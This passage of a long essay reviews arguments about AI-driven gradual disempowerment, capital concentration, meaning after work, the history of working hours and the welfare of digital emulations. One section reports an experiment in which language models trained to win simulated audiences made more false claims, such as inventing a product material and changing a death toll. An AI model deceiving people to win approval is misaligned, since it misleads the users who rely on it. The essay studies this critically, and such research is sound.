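Kulveit and colleagues think these failures would reinforce one another. If companies in a country replaced most of their workers, the government would lose most of its income tax and come to rely on a few AI companies for revenue. Ministers would then listen to those companies more than to voters and relax the rules that had slowed automation. Meanwhile, AI systems would produce most of the news and entertainment. People who spent their days with AI advisers and companions would come to think it natural to leave decisions to them, and would vote accordingly. If people who had lost their wages then asked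 the state for an income, they would become more dependent on a government that no longer relied on their taxes.

The loss might be only relative at first. If people's spending doubles from 100 to 200 while the whole economy grows from 100 to 2,000, they are twice as rich but direct only a tenth of what the economy does. Their loss becomes absolute if growing industries outbid them for land, energy and other things they need to live, as could happen if a field earns more under solar panels than under wheat. Some would think a doubled income makes up for the relative loss. In Ruan's theory, gains elsewhere cannot make up for certain losses, so more comfort might not compensate people for losing control of their lives.

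Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar argument earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expected competing companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to whichever AI systems performed best.

Unlike digital workers on a subsistence wage, people the economy no longer needs have plenty of time for friends. They would lose friendship, play and art only if they could no longer afford to live, or if software competing for their attention crowded these things out.

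In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) describes how the change might begin on a small scale, arguing that institutions will come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. Software in a benefits office, for example, might decide a claim in a second when an official takes half an hour. If managers then let officials review fewer claims each year, eventually nobody will have enough practice to tell whether the software is right, and an applicant who objects will have no one competent to appeal to.

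*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines people's real conversations with chatbots for signs of disempowerment, meaning that users might come away with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. Taking advice does not count by itself. This matters here because teams of people and AI systems might suffer from such distortions and still outcompete people working without AI. A growing share of important work would then drift away from what people value, even though a person still took part in all of it.

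### Whether anyone would stay in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replied that some people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, copying them may drive those wages down to subsistence, so most income still goes to human owners. If their wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

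In Davidson's second case, the cheap copying that threatens digital workers gives human owners reason to feel secure, because a larger share of income goes to whoever owns the hardware. Davidson therefore expects a small number of people to end up with wealth and power, rather than everyone losing them.

He makes a similar argument about culture. AI systems may produce nearly everything people watch and read, but people with money will still decide what to pay for. Those who let addictive software run their lives will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. This argument seems too hopeful, because it can take people many years to see that a habit is harming them, and the software will keep changing. Advertisers and entertainers also help form the tastes that customers pay to satisfy.

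Davidson questions how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could lose control without noticing. He argues that truthful AI advisers would warn them, and that a group that small should be able to reach an agreement. He guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times as likely as a future in which engineers have made AI do what people want but all humans still lose power.

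Yet when Davidson tried to write the most plausible version of the story, he found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones adapting their systems for customers. People who let AI systems act freely get ahead of their neighbours, so they adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that nothing more than 20 years away matters. They also prefer AI advisers that play down the danger. A shrinking minority sees what is happening and invests carefully, but has to use the same flawed systems to keep up.

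People can also keep a formal position after losing its power. The British tax authority still collects money in the King's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends it. An owner whose AI systems made every business decision might be in a similar position. But the British kings' loss of power was plain to see. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688 after an invasion that many leading subjects supported.

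In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out struggles of this kind. He complains that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes the problem worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He thinks people would discuss what was happening, form movements and fight over it. Their expectations alone could change events, just as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can start the withdrawals that ruin it. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could come before the technology people fear.

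This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but people would have less leverage as automation advanced. A strike works only while someone needs the strikers' labour, and a mutiny requires an army of human soldiers. Davidson thinks the process is gradual enough that people can safely wait until they understand it better, but that is true only if they act while they still have that leverage.

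According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, but only if they had lost both their influence and every realistic way to recover it. A generation that lives on payments from AI companies and can still vote to raise them has not reached that point. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that discusses corporations run by AI, says that such corporations may grow rich, but that governments can tax them and humans will still have the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would question how long a government that did not need its voters would keep obeying them.

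*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the gradual disempowerment framework assumes present institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If institutions serve people less well than that, people have less influence to lose than the framework suggests, and are less able to stop its decline.

### Living on capital

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's humans earn almost nothing by working but live comfortably off their property. They start out owning most of the land, buildings and shares, and he expects the emulation economy to double in size every month or so. At that rate, $10,000 in shares that grew as fast as the economy would be worth about $41 million after a year. Hanson accepts that people with no property, and nobody willing to support them, might starve.

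In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider who would receive such an income. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless something like a war or a spendthrift heir breaks up the fortunes. They think he was wrong about the past because capital used to need labour. A worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer, so as owners accumulated hammers, each one earned less and wages rose. In rich countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 percent. If robots could do every job, capital would no longer need workers, and its share would rise towards 100 percent.

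Incomes would then be roughly as unequal as wealth is. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and in 2022 about 42 percent held no shares. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in property, mainly their own homes, which are of no use in building robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at a level such as 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

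Differences in saving would push inequality higher. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One family reinvests everything, and the other spends half its return on travel, concerts and dinners with friends. After 50 years the second family is about 117 times as rich as when it started, but the first is about 78 times as rich as the second. Competitive selection can therefore work on owners as well as on workers. Owners who spend more on enjoyment control a shrinking share of the world's wealth, as Bostrom's eudaemonic agents do, though they never have to give up that enjoyment.

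Ownership also differs between countries. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an economy in which AI profits can cross borders. In the model, a country that owns its automation mainly faces inequality among its citizens, while a country that imports automation loses tax revenue and foreigners gradually acquire its capital. Taxing residents' wealth does not solve this, because the new owners live abroad. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries have been catching up by importing equipment and know-how that make their workers more productive, which would no longer help if nobody needed those workers.

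The economy needs people as savers as well as workers, and it could stop needing them as either. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that further automation requires investment, some of which comes from workers' savings. If machines cut wages too quickly, automation could run short of funds. They define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of physical capital and AI labour are enough to pay for continued automation.

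Suppose the next stage of automation costs 20. Owners earn 40 from physical capital and 20 from AI labour, and human workers earn 40. If owners save 30 percent of their income, they provide 18, and workers' savings have to cover the other 2. Now suppose owners earn 38 from physical capital and 37 from AI labour, and workers earn 20. Total income has fallen from 100 to 95, but owners save 22.5 and no longer need workers' savings. In Edhan and Hellman's model, too, automation can become more able to finance itself while lowering output.

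Breakaway does not have to make workers poorer. In the same model, more AI labour lowers human workers' income if it is a close enough substitute for their labour, and raises it otherwise. Near full automation, total wages can fall because fewer jobs remain, while average pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. The owners may also be ordinary people with pensions. But workers lose a source of influence when their savings no longer matter to investors.

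All these calculations depend on property rights lasting. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises, but thinks those premises leave out the main danger. They require humans to keep owning most of the capital, governments to respect claims on whole galaxies, and owners to make sensible decisions among minds far more capable than their own. If AI systems are allowed to own property, Mowshowitz expects them to end up with all of it, because those that seek the highest returns will get them.

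Davidson replies that an AI system would gain no competitive advantage from owning money itself, because a human can tell it to make as much as possible on her behalf and never interfere. This works if the system is loyal and a court will enforce her claim to the proceeds. Unlike a worker, who can earn more, someone who lives entirely on capital cannot recover from a single successful theft by a machine, a neighbour or a government.

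Trammell and Patel think ordinary people could keep enough power to defend themselves. They note that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that the ability to cause damage may remain widespread. They compare political power to physical fitness, which people used to get from work and now have to maintain at the gym. Mowshowitz doubts that people could keep this power, because he expects the human share of military power to disappear along with the human share of production.

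He is much less troubled by inequality itself. He would be happy with freedom from ageing and a thousand times his present wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could support everyone in comfort, provided that whoever held power was willing to collect and distribute it.

### What is left to do

Twenty years after describing the all-work-and-no-fun scenario, Bostrom (2024) asked in *Deep Utopia* what would give people's lives meaning if they kept their property and everyone had enough. John Maynard Keynes worried in 1930 about how people would fill their time once they had little need to work, but Bostrom considers a more extreme condition.

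Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". In his review of *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) says Bostrom regards this problem as fairly superficial. A retired teacher, for example, no longer earns a salary, but she still has practical reasons to exercise, study Italian and cook for her family. For people in her position, Bostrom proposes a leisure culture that would teach them to enjoy art, sport, nature, food, conversation and spiritual life. He gives historical examples of societies that managed something similar, and Hammerton found them persuasive.

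"Deep redundancy" begins when the teacher loses her remaining practical reasons to make an effort. Tiny robots keep her muscles in condition while she sleeps, an edit to her brain gives her perfect Italian, and a machine cooks better than she can. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental", because no practical purpose requires human effort.

Under deep redundancy, people can still do the things they do now, but they may enjoy some of them less because those activities are no longer useful. Colleagues who play football because they like it lose nothing, and a man who runs only for his health can stop. People do many other things partly for enjoyment and partly because they are useful. Someone who grows vegetables may love gardening partly because her family eats what she grows, and may enjoy it less once they no longer need her to grow food.

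Bostrom offers several answers, which Alexander, in his review of the book, arranges by how strictly a person defines cheating. At worst, technology could supply endless bliss, including the feeling that life is full of meaning. Anyone who finds that hollow could spend eternity appreciating art, with enhanced powers of understanding. Profound works might eventually run out, but humbler pleasures renew themselves. Bostrom suggests that a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one you drank a century earlier.

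People who want difficulty and a chance of failure could turn to sports and games. Climbers still climb mountains that a helicopter could take them up, because the ride would not count. Someone stricter might insist on making a difference to somebody. Bostrom imagines that one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, which gives the climber a reason to go. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks a contest that a whole community cares about would be more natural. People could also honour the wishes of dead relatives or keep religious rituals such as fasts, which a robot cannot observe for them.

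Friendship seems to fit this last answer better than any of Bostrom's games. A machine could drive the retired teacher to hospital more safely than her oldest friend, but if she wants that friend beside her, nobody else will do. She hasn't invented this wish to give her friend a purpose. People would still need one another in this way, unless they came to prefer AI companions or edited the wish out of their minds.

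Whether such lives would be meaningful depends partly on what meaning is. Hammerton explains that on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are all redundant would fail that test. Bostrom replies that people can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and he develops a theory of meaning on which that could be enough. Hammerton thinks the theory deserves consideration but complains that Bostrom does not defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh great pleasure against a loss of meaning, which we would need to know to judge whether life in his utopia would be better than life now.

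Alexander doubts that even sport would survive perfect knowledge. If a computer could work out from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much she could lift in two years, competitors would have little left to discover. And if people had artificial bodies, the richest could buy the strongest ones. Religion might suffer too, since worship could become a routine chore if superintelligent minds found out which religion was true.

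His objection is stronger for champions than for everyone else. Most people who enter a marathon know they will not win, and many can predict their time to within a few minutes. People kept playing chess after computers began to beat the world champion. Perfect forecasts would take the suspense out of some contests, but they would not stop friends from enjoying a game.

Alexander's favorite part of the book was a brief suggestion of zones where the machines do not help. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would die. Alexander wonders whether the climber should have a safe word that brings rescue, and whether the law should allow zones without one. He also imagines farming villages where people go hungry if the corn fails. The villagers would have chosen that life for its own sake, but having given up any way to call for help, they would have to work to eat.

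## What working hours show about competition and free time

Farming seems to have spread largely through competition between societies, so most people who have lived by it had less choice than the villagers in Alexander's thought experiment, who farm because they want to. If competition uses up free time, the change from foraging to farming is one of the first places to look for that effect.

### Foragers and farmers

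No records of working hours survive from the Stone Age, so anthropologists study living people who forage, farm or do both. In 2019 Mark Dyble and colleagues published a comparison of camps of the Agta, a people of about 10,000 in the northern Philippines. Some camps live almost entirely by hunting, fishing and gathering, while others mostly grow rice. At regular intervals through the day, the researchers recorded what 359 people in ten camps were doing. Those who mainly foraged worked outside camp for about 20 hours a week, and those who mainly farmed did so for about 30. Women in the camps that farmed most had about half as much leisure as women in camps that only foraged.

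The camps share a language and a landscape, so this is a fairer test than comparing, say, Kalahari hunters with Chinese peasants. But nobody assigned camps to farming at random, and the foragers have farmers as neighbours. According to *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, the foragers trade about 28 percent of their foraged food by weight, usually for rice, and get roughly three times as many calories in return. If the food they trade is typical of the rest, this raises their total calories by more than half. Before foragers could trade for rice, they may have had to work longer.

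Also in 2019, Rahul Bhui, Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich examined whether people work more once they produce for a market. They pooled 45,019 observations of 863 adults in eight small-scale societies and added averages from 14 industrialised countries. Men's work rose from about 45 hours a week to 55 as they moved to fully commercial labour, while women worked nearly 55 hours a week with or without a market. Both studies link economic change to longer work, but mainly women lost leisure among the Agta, whereas men did in the larger sample.

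Total hours can also fail to show a change in how work is spread over time. *Oil palm and gendered time use* compares two sites in West Kalimantan, Indonesia, one where people practise swidden farming (clearing a patch of forest, cropping it for a while and moving on) and one where they grow oil palm. Swidden farmers described bursts of hard labour followed by rest, whereas people at the oil palm site said the pressure was constant. Women there went home during official breaks to start cooking, often against their supervisors' instructions, and also gave up leisure in the evening. These are people's own accounts from one district, but the women were losing the time they used to spend resting and seeing each other.

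Foragers and early farmers both lived close to subsistence over the long run, yet foragers seem to have kept a good deal of leisure. Free time depends on how much another hour of work would produce, as well as on income. A hunter who doubles his hours soon depletes the game around the camp, so he gains little by giving up time to sit and talk. A rice farmer who weeds for another hour usually gets more rice, and over generations the families with more rice can raise more children.

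### How the industrial working day grew and shrank

Working hours rose during early industrialization before they fell. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth estimated that the English working year grew by about a fifth or more between 1760 and 1830. He used the testimony of court witnesses, who often mentioned what they had been doing when they saw a crime. Much of the increase came from lost days off, including "Saint Monday", the custom of skipping work after Sunday's drinking. Competition is only one possible reason for the increase. The historian Jan de Vries thinks many households chose to work more so that they could buy tea, sugar and cotton cloth.

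*The times they are not changin'* (Huberman and Minns, 2007) compiles a series of working hours that starts in 1870, when a full-time industrial worker typically worked something like 3,000 hours a year, or 60 hours a week for 50 weeks. DataHub's *Working Hours*, which republishes the series for 12 countries, gives a range of 1,340 to 1,840 hours in 2000, roughly half the 1870 figure. Our World in Data reports that most workers had one regular day off a week until the 1940s, when two became usual. Later reductions came largely as holidays, sick leave and earlier retirement. These averages leave out housework and fall when more people take part-time jobs, but neither comes close to accounting for a fall of this size.

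Between 1870 and 1913, trade between countries grew, and steamships and railways put Belgian mills in direct competition with British ones. Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found that Britain began the period with the shortest working year and Belgium with the longest. Some continental countries then came closer to British hours, whereas a simple version of the competition argument predicts that trade would force every country down to the worst conditions, raising British hours towards Belgian ones. Huberman found no race to the bottom, and only partial evidence of a race to the top, because each country's laws, unions and politics affected how its hours changed.

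Rising pay accounts for part of the fall in working hours. A worker on £1 an hour who works 60 hours takes home £60. If her pay doubles, each hour off costs her twice as much, which gives her a reason to work more. But she is also richer, and can have both more money and more time, for example by working 45 hours for £90. Over the twentieth century the second effect was mostly stronger. A worker on a subsistence wage cannot choose shorter hours, because she needs all her pay to live.

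Bargaining power also affected working hours. When the carpenter Samuel Parnell landed in New Zealand in 1840, a merchant asked him to build a store. Parnell agreed on condition that he worked only eight hours a day. The merchant objected that carpenters in London worked much longer, but he gave in because the new settlement had hardly any carpenters. Parnell and other workmen then met arriving ships to persuade newcomers to hold out for the same terms.

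Researchers disagree about how much governments affected working hours. Huberman and Minns argue that the gap between long American and short European hours began well before the 1980s, when most people date it. *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that Americans, Canadians and Australians have tended to work longer than their incomes would predict since about 1900, and that inequality and the strength of labour affected hours before 1913 much as they did after 1970. Henning (2019), in *The Logic of Another Time and Place*, uses New Zealand's history to dispute the conclusion readers might draw from this, that policy cannot change such old habits, and also disputes the method behind it. New Zealand's first Labour government made the 40-hour week the norm in 1936, which suggests that law can change working hours.

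Individual firms sometimes shortened the working day without a law requiring it. In 1930 the cereal maker Kellogg's cut shifts at its factory in Battle Creek, Michigan, from eight hours to six, partly to create jobs in the Depression. Some departments kept the six-hour shift until 1985, so one firm could offer more free time for decades and stay in business, as critics of Cohen would expect. But few other firms copied it, and after the Second World War most of Kellogg's own workers went back to eight hours for the extra pay.

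### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years people in the leading economies would be four to eight times as rich. He thought they would then need to work only about 15 hours a week, mainly to satisfy an old habit of working. With four years left, income per head in Britain and the United States is around five times what it was, as he predicted, but people still work much more than 15 hours a week. In 2023 the average worker put in about 1,800 hours in the United States and 1,340 in Germany, or 35 and 26 hours a week averaged over the whole year.

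Keynes's prediction of a 15-hour work week looks less wrong when working hours are averaged over a lifetime. Someone who works 35 hours a week from the age of 20 to 65 and dies at 82 has averaged about 25 hours a week as an adult. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that American men gained six to nine hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, and women four to eight, mostly because men did less paid work and women less housework.

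Still, people took most of their productivity gains as goods rather than free time. By the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, an American worker produced about 15 times as much per hour at the end of the twentieth century as in 1870. She could have produced an 1870 worker's yearly output in around 200 hours, or four hours a week. Cohen would say that firms had steered her towards the goods, but she might answer that someone living on an 1870 income had no antibiotics and very little hot water.

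Keynes himself saw a difficulty with his forecast. He distinguished needs that people have whatever their neighbours own from the desire to be ahead of them, and admitted that this desire might have no limit. If ten families want the one house beside a good school, and each parent works five more hours a week to outbid the rest, the price rises, one family still gets the house, and all ten have less free time. The competition resembles Alexander's fish farm example, except that the families lose leisure instead of profit. Nobody knows how much of the gap between Keynes's 15 hours and actual working hours such competition explains.

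Law firms, which have much in common with the employers of Hanson's contract lawyer, provide better evidence. In a 1996 paper, Renée Landers, James Rebitzer and Lowell Taylor reported a survey of junior lawyers at two large American firms. Partners could not easily see who was committed to the job, so they treated long hours as a sign of commitment when choosing whom to promote. Each junior lawyer therefore had a reason to work longer than she wanted, and the others had to do the same to keep up. Most said they would prefer slightly shorter hours at the same pay to slightly higher pay for the same hours. Competition was taking leisure that these lawyers wanted back. But they were well paid and competing for a partnership, and any of them could have left for a less demanding job.

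### Rivalry between states

Countries compete, as firms do, and a country that loses may not get a second chance. In *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that governments cannot organise society however they like, because a state must be organised well enough to survive its neighbours. They write that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", a line that Kulveit and colleagues quote.

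The argument implies that a useful invention can leave people worse off even if nobody misuses it. Suppose every existing state has a strength of 10 and its people have a welfare of 6. An invention then makes two new kinds of state possible, one with a welfare of 9 and a strength of 8, the other with a welfare of 3 and a strength of 12. Everyone would rather live in the first. But once one government builds the second, its neighbours must follow or risk conquest, and everyone ends up with a welfare of 3.

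The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, retells two of the paper's historical examples. Bronze weapons were excellent, but bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else. Ironworking later made it possible to arm much of the population. Infantry replaced chariots, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell.

The logic of the model is sound, but its examples are easy to pick after the fact. Rome fought with iron weapons and relied on slave labor. Welfare in the model also covers much more than leisure, so a state could treat its people better in most respects while working them harder.

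France gives a more direct example. In 1936 a left-wing government cut the legal working week from 48 hours to 40 and gave workers two weeks of paid holiday. Germany was rearming rapidly. In November 1938 the finance minister, Paul Reynaud, loosened the 40-hour limit by decree and told the country that the week with two Sundays was over. Unions called a general strike, which failed. A democracy had given up free time to keep pace with a rival, much as Bostrom expects countries to do. But France kept the paid holiday, and French employees now get five weeks.

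### AI and the length of the workday

If a chatbot halves the time it takes to write a report, the writer could go home early or write two reports. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied which happens using the American Time Use Survey, whose interviewers ask people about everything they did the day before. Their sample excluded the technology industry and included 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, surveyed from 2004 to 2023. These people averaged 35.2 hours of work and 55.3 hours of leisure a week. The leisure figure includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent sleeping, eating and washing.

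ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and few people had planned for it. Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations by how much tools like it could do for them, then compared changes between 2022 and 2023. Workers three-quarters of the way up the ranking gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative to workers a quarter of the way up. Over the full two decades, using a broader measure based on AI patents, the same step up the ranking was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that when they compared each occupation only with itself over time.

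People in exposed jobs mostly lost leisure time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling. They watched television and played video games about as much as before. If that pattern is real, time with friends is easier to give up than television when time is short, perhaps because friends have to be free at the same time.

Jiang and colleagues think longer hours have several causes. AI makes an hour of many people's work more valuable, and hourly pay was higher in jobs that AI complements. It also helps employers see who is working. Among jobs that people could do from home, those most open to AI monitoring gained about 2.2 hours a week after 2020, again comparing the upper and lower parts of the ranking. Self-employed people, who have no boss to watch them, showed no such effect.

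The increase in working hours linked to AI depended on whether firms were competing for workers or for customers. Where employers struggled to keep skilled staff, the increase was smaller by about 2.9 hours a week, roughly enough to cancel the average increase of 2.8. Hours rose more where firms sold products much like their rivals', though one of the two measures of product similarity gave a weak result.

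The ChatGPT figure is doubtful. Jiang and colleagues cite a survey in which only a third of organisations had adopted generative AI in 2023. If the effect came only through those organisations, their workers would have needed about 11 extra hours a week to produce an average of 3.75. The data on working hours also come from different people each year, and they record people's occupations but not whether they used AI. Many exposed jobs are office jobs, where arrangements for working at home were still changing in 2023. The smaller estimate over two decades is more believable, though jobs that attract AI patents may have been getting more demanding anyway.

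Studies of people who used the tools have found less gloomy results. Eleanor Dillon and colleagues reported in 2025 on an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. They randomly chose some of the workers to receive an AI assistant built into their email and documents. Those who used it spent about two fewer hours a week on email and did less work outside normal hours, while their other tasks hardly changed. Random assignment makes this the strongest design of the group, but the experiment lasted only six months, so employers had little time to raise their expectations.

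Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI chatbots to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3 percent of their time, yet their recorded hours and earnings barely changed. If both figures are right, the saved time, a little over an hour a week, went into other tasks or a slower pace of work.

In a study published in 2026, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye found a pattern closer to the one Jiang and colleagues describe. They followed an American technology company of about 200 people for eight months. Employees with AI tools worked faster, took on tasks colleagues used to do, and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings, often without anyone asking them to. We can't generalize from one enthusiastic firm to the average workplace, but the study shows how a tool that saves time on every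 task can fill the day by making it so easy to start another.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition might squeeze out honesty as well as free time, and researchers can test this quickly on language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, which takes its title from Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) set up a contest in which only pleasing an audience counted.

El and Zou used two small models, Qwen and Llama, with 8 billion parameters each. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same real product, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities, played by another model, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the winning pitch. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They repeated the exercise with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. They instructed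 the models to stay truthful.

At best, the trained Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time. El and Zou also had a separate model check the messages for misconduct. The table gives the percentage it flagged before and after the second kind of training.

| Misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
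| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| False claims in campaigns | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |

Misconduct rose in nine of the ten cases. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check whether a material was invented. In Armstrong's terms, a persuasive lie could make up for a missing fact, and the contest did not require a minimum level of truth.

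The results support the theory less clearly than the title suggests. Most of the rates stayed low, and a rise of 40 percent meant only a rise from 0.9 to 1.3 in every hundred messages. Llama's posts won more often after training and contained fewer false claims, so winning did not always require dishonesty. Qwen's sales pitches fit the theory even less well. They misrepresented products more often after training but won almost no more often than before, so some of the change may come from the retraining itself and not from what the audience rewarded. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen pitches would help to separate the two.

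Training Llama with simulated customers made its product descriptions more appealing to real people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of descriptions, one written before training and one after, and participants chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent. It is unclear from this test whether the dishonesty Llama learned in training caused that preference.

### Value capture

Unlike El and Zou's models, people have aims of their own, and the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how people can lose those aims even when no one outcompetes them. In what he calls "value capture", someone whose values are rich and hard to put into words enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number. She gradually comes to base her decisions on that version.

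A woman takes up walking, for example, because she likes the canal, her neighbour's company and the feeling of having been outside. She buys a watch that counts her steps, and at first the count encourages her. A few months later she is walking alone, because her neighbour is slow, and she has swapped the canal for a loop around the car park that gets her to 10,000 steps before dinner. She has as much free time as ever, and she would say her walks are going well.

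Nobody forced the walker to do this. A worker who gives up her evenings to keep up with rivals still wants them and will take them back if she gets the chance, whereas the walker has stopped wanting what she gave up. Value capture can therefore take the play out of a hobby even in a rich society with short hours. Competition can contribute to this, because institutions favor numbers that let them compare people, and whoever scores best tends to get the money or the promotion.

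Nguyen does not object to all simple goals. He has written admiringly about games, in which players agree to care intensely about an otherwise pointless goal, such as getting a ball through a hoop. This does no harm because they stop pursuing the goal when the game ends, but step counts, grades and follower numbers have no set end. It is hard to say how common the problem is, because the people affected are bad at recognizing it in themselves. Tracking a number can also help people return to an aim they had neglected, and many people with step counters simply walk more.

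### Scarce workers and rising pay

Working hours fell in the industrial world while workers were hard to replace and their pay was rising. If the merchant in New Zealand could have copied a London carpenter who was used to longer hours, he would have had no reason to accept Parnell's demand for shorter hours.

No employer could copy or edit the workers in these records. The lawyers who stayed late to win promotion still disliked doing so, which is why the researchers could find this in a survey. The workers also needed sleep, and no firm had designed their childhoods. Customs about work took decades to change, whereas El and Zou's models changed after one pass through training material based on 1,024 examples.

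Modern workers are also far from subsistence. An American who takes Friday off can usually still pay the rent. The foragers and farmers lived much closer to subsistence and are the better guide in that respect, but hunger and disease limited their numbers, and muscle fatigue limited how long they could work each day. An emulation earning a subsistence wage would have the same reason as a farmer to work another hour, but it would not have a winter season with little work to do.

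## Whether a world of contented workers would be a bad one

An emulation that never gets a break from work might never want one. An employer who can choose whom to copy and then edit the copies has little use for workers who miss their friends, and could fill an economy with people who would rather work than do anything else. These workers would be conscious and would like their lives, so anyone who still thinks their world would be a bad one has to explain why.

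### What mood an employer would choose

It is uncertain whether the workers would be content. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage of *Superintelligence* (pages 207 to 210), Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to answer by imagining themselves in the job. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but a worker with a different mind might not. Surveys of people today don't help much either. On a four-point scale the average answer is 3.1, and most respondents call themselves at least quite happy, but emulations might work much harder than the respondents do, and they would be free of aches, hunger and bad smells.

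Bostrom thinks such comparisons are largely irrelevant, because the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery could set a worker's mood directly. In an unregulated economy, the investors who own the workers would choose whichever mood yielded the most output.

There is some reason to hope that workers in such a world would be happy. If people in most times, places and occupations have been at least moderately happy, happiness probably helped them survive, and it might help future workers compete. But what helped hunter-gatherers may not help an edited emulation in a virtual office. Bostrom suggests that cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular, by signalling good health and good standing in the group. In that case we are more cheerful than our work requires, and an employer who doesn't care whether his workers are popular could reduce their cheerfulness.

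Joyful people may also be more prone to flights of fancy, which employers might not want in most jobs. Perhaps the most productive worker is a sullen or anxious one who thinks only about finishing the task without a mistake. Bostrom imagines someone gasping for air on a steep treadmill, with no break until she dies in 49 years. But if "joyful eagerness" is the best state for most jobs, he thinks the emulation economy could be something like paradise. He claims only that we do not know which it would be.

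The feeling that makes workers most productive may vary from job to job. If eagerness works best in 99 percent of jobs and dread in the rest, an economy of 10 trillion workers would contain 100 billion frightened workers, about twelve times the number of people alive today.

Bostrom would like workers to be able to choose death if their lives became permanently worse than not existing. An investor would then have to keep each worker's life at least tolerable, or lose her. But this option would not help a worker whose employer had edited out her ability to want to die.

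### Hanson and Caplan on poor, busy lives

Hanson defends the lives of emulations mainly by describing their circumstances. In passages of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes to attack them, he says that poor emulations need not suffer exhaustion, grime or sudden death, and that most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging. Poverty would also hurt less than it does now, because most emulations would be poor and poverty would not mean low status. They would have excellent entertainment in their free time and a comfortable retirement. Hanson reminds readers who find subsistence wages frightening that nearly all animals have lived at subsistence level, as nearly all humans did until a few hundred years ago and a billion still do.

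Caplan replies that no middle-class parent would feel better about a child's future poverty after hearing that almost every animal had been poor too. He also expects owners to rule emulations by fear, which would make the emulations' lives much worse than Hanson describes.

The parent's reaction is a good answer to the view that a common misfortune cannot be a bad one. It is a weaker answer to the claim that many poor people have had lives worth living, which is hard to deny. The child in Caplan's example has lost a middle-class life that was possible, while an emulation who exists only because somebody needed another cheap contract lawyer has not lost a better life of her own. Employers would also gain little by terrifying their emulations, since Caplan himself expects them to copy docile workaholics.

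### A worker who loves bolts

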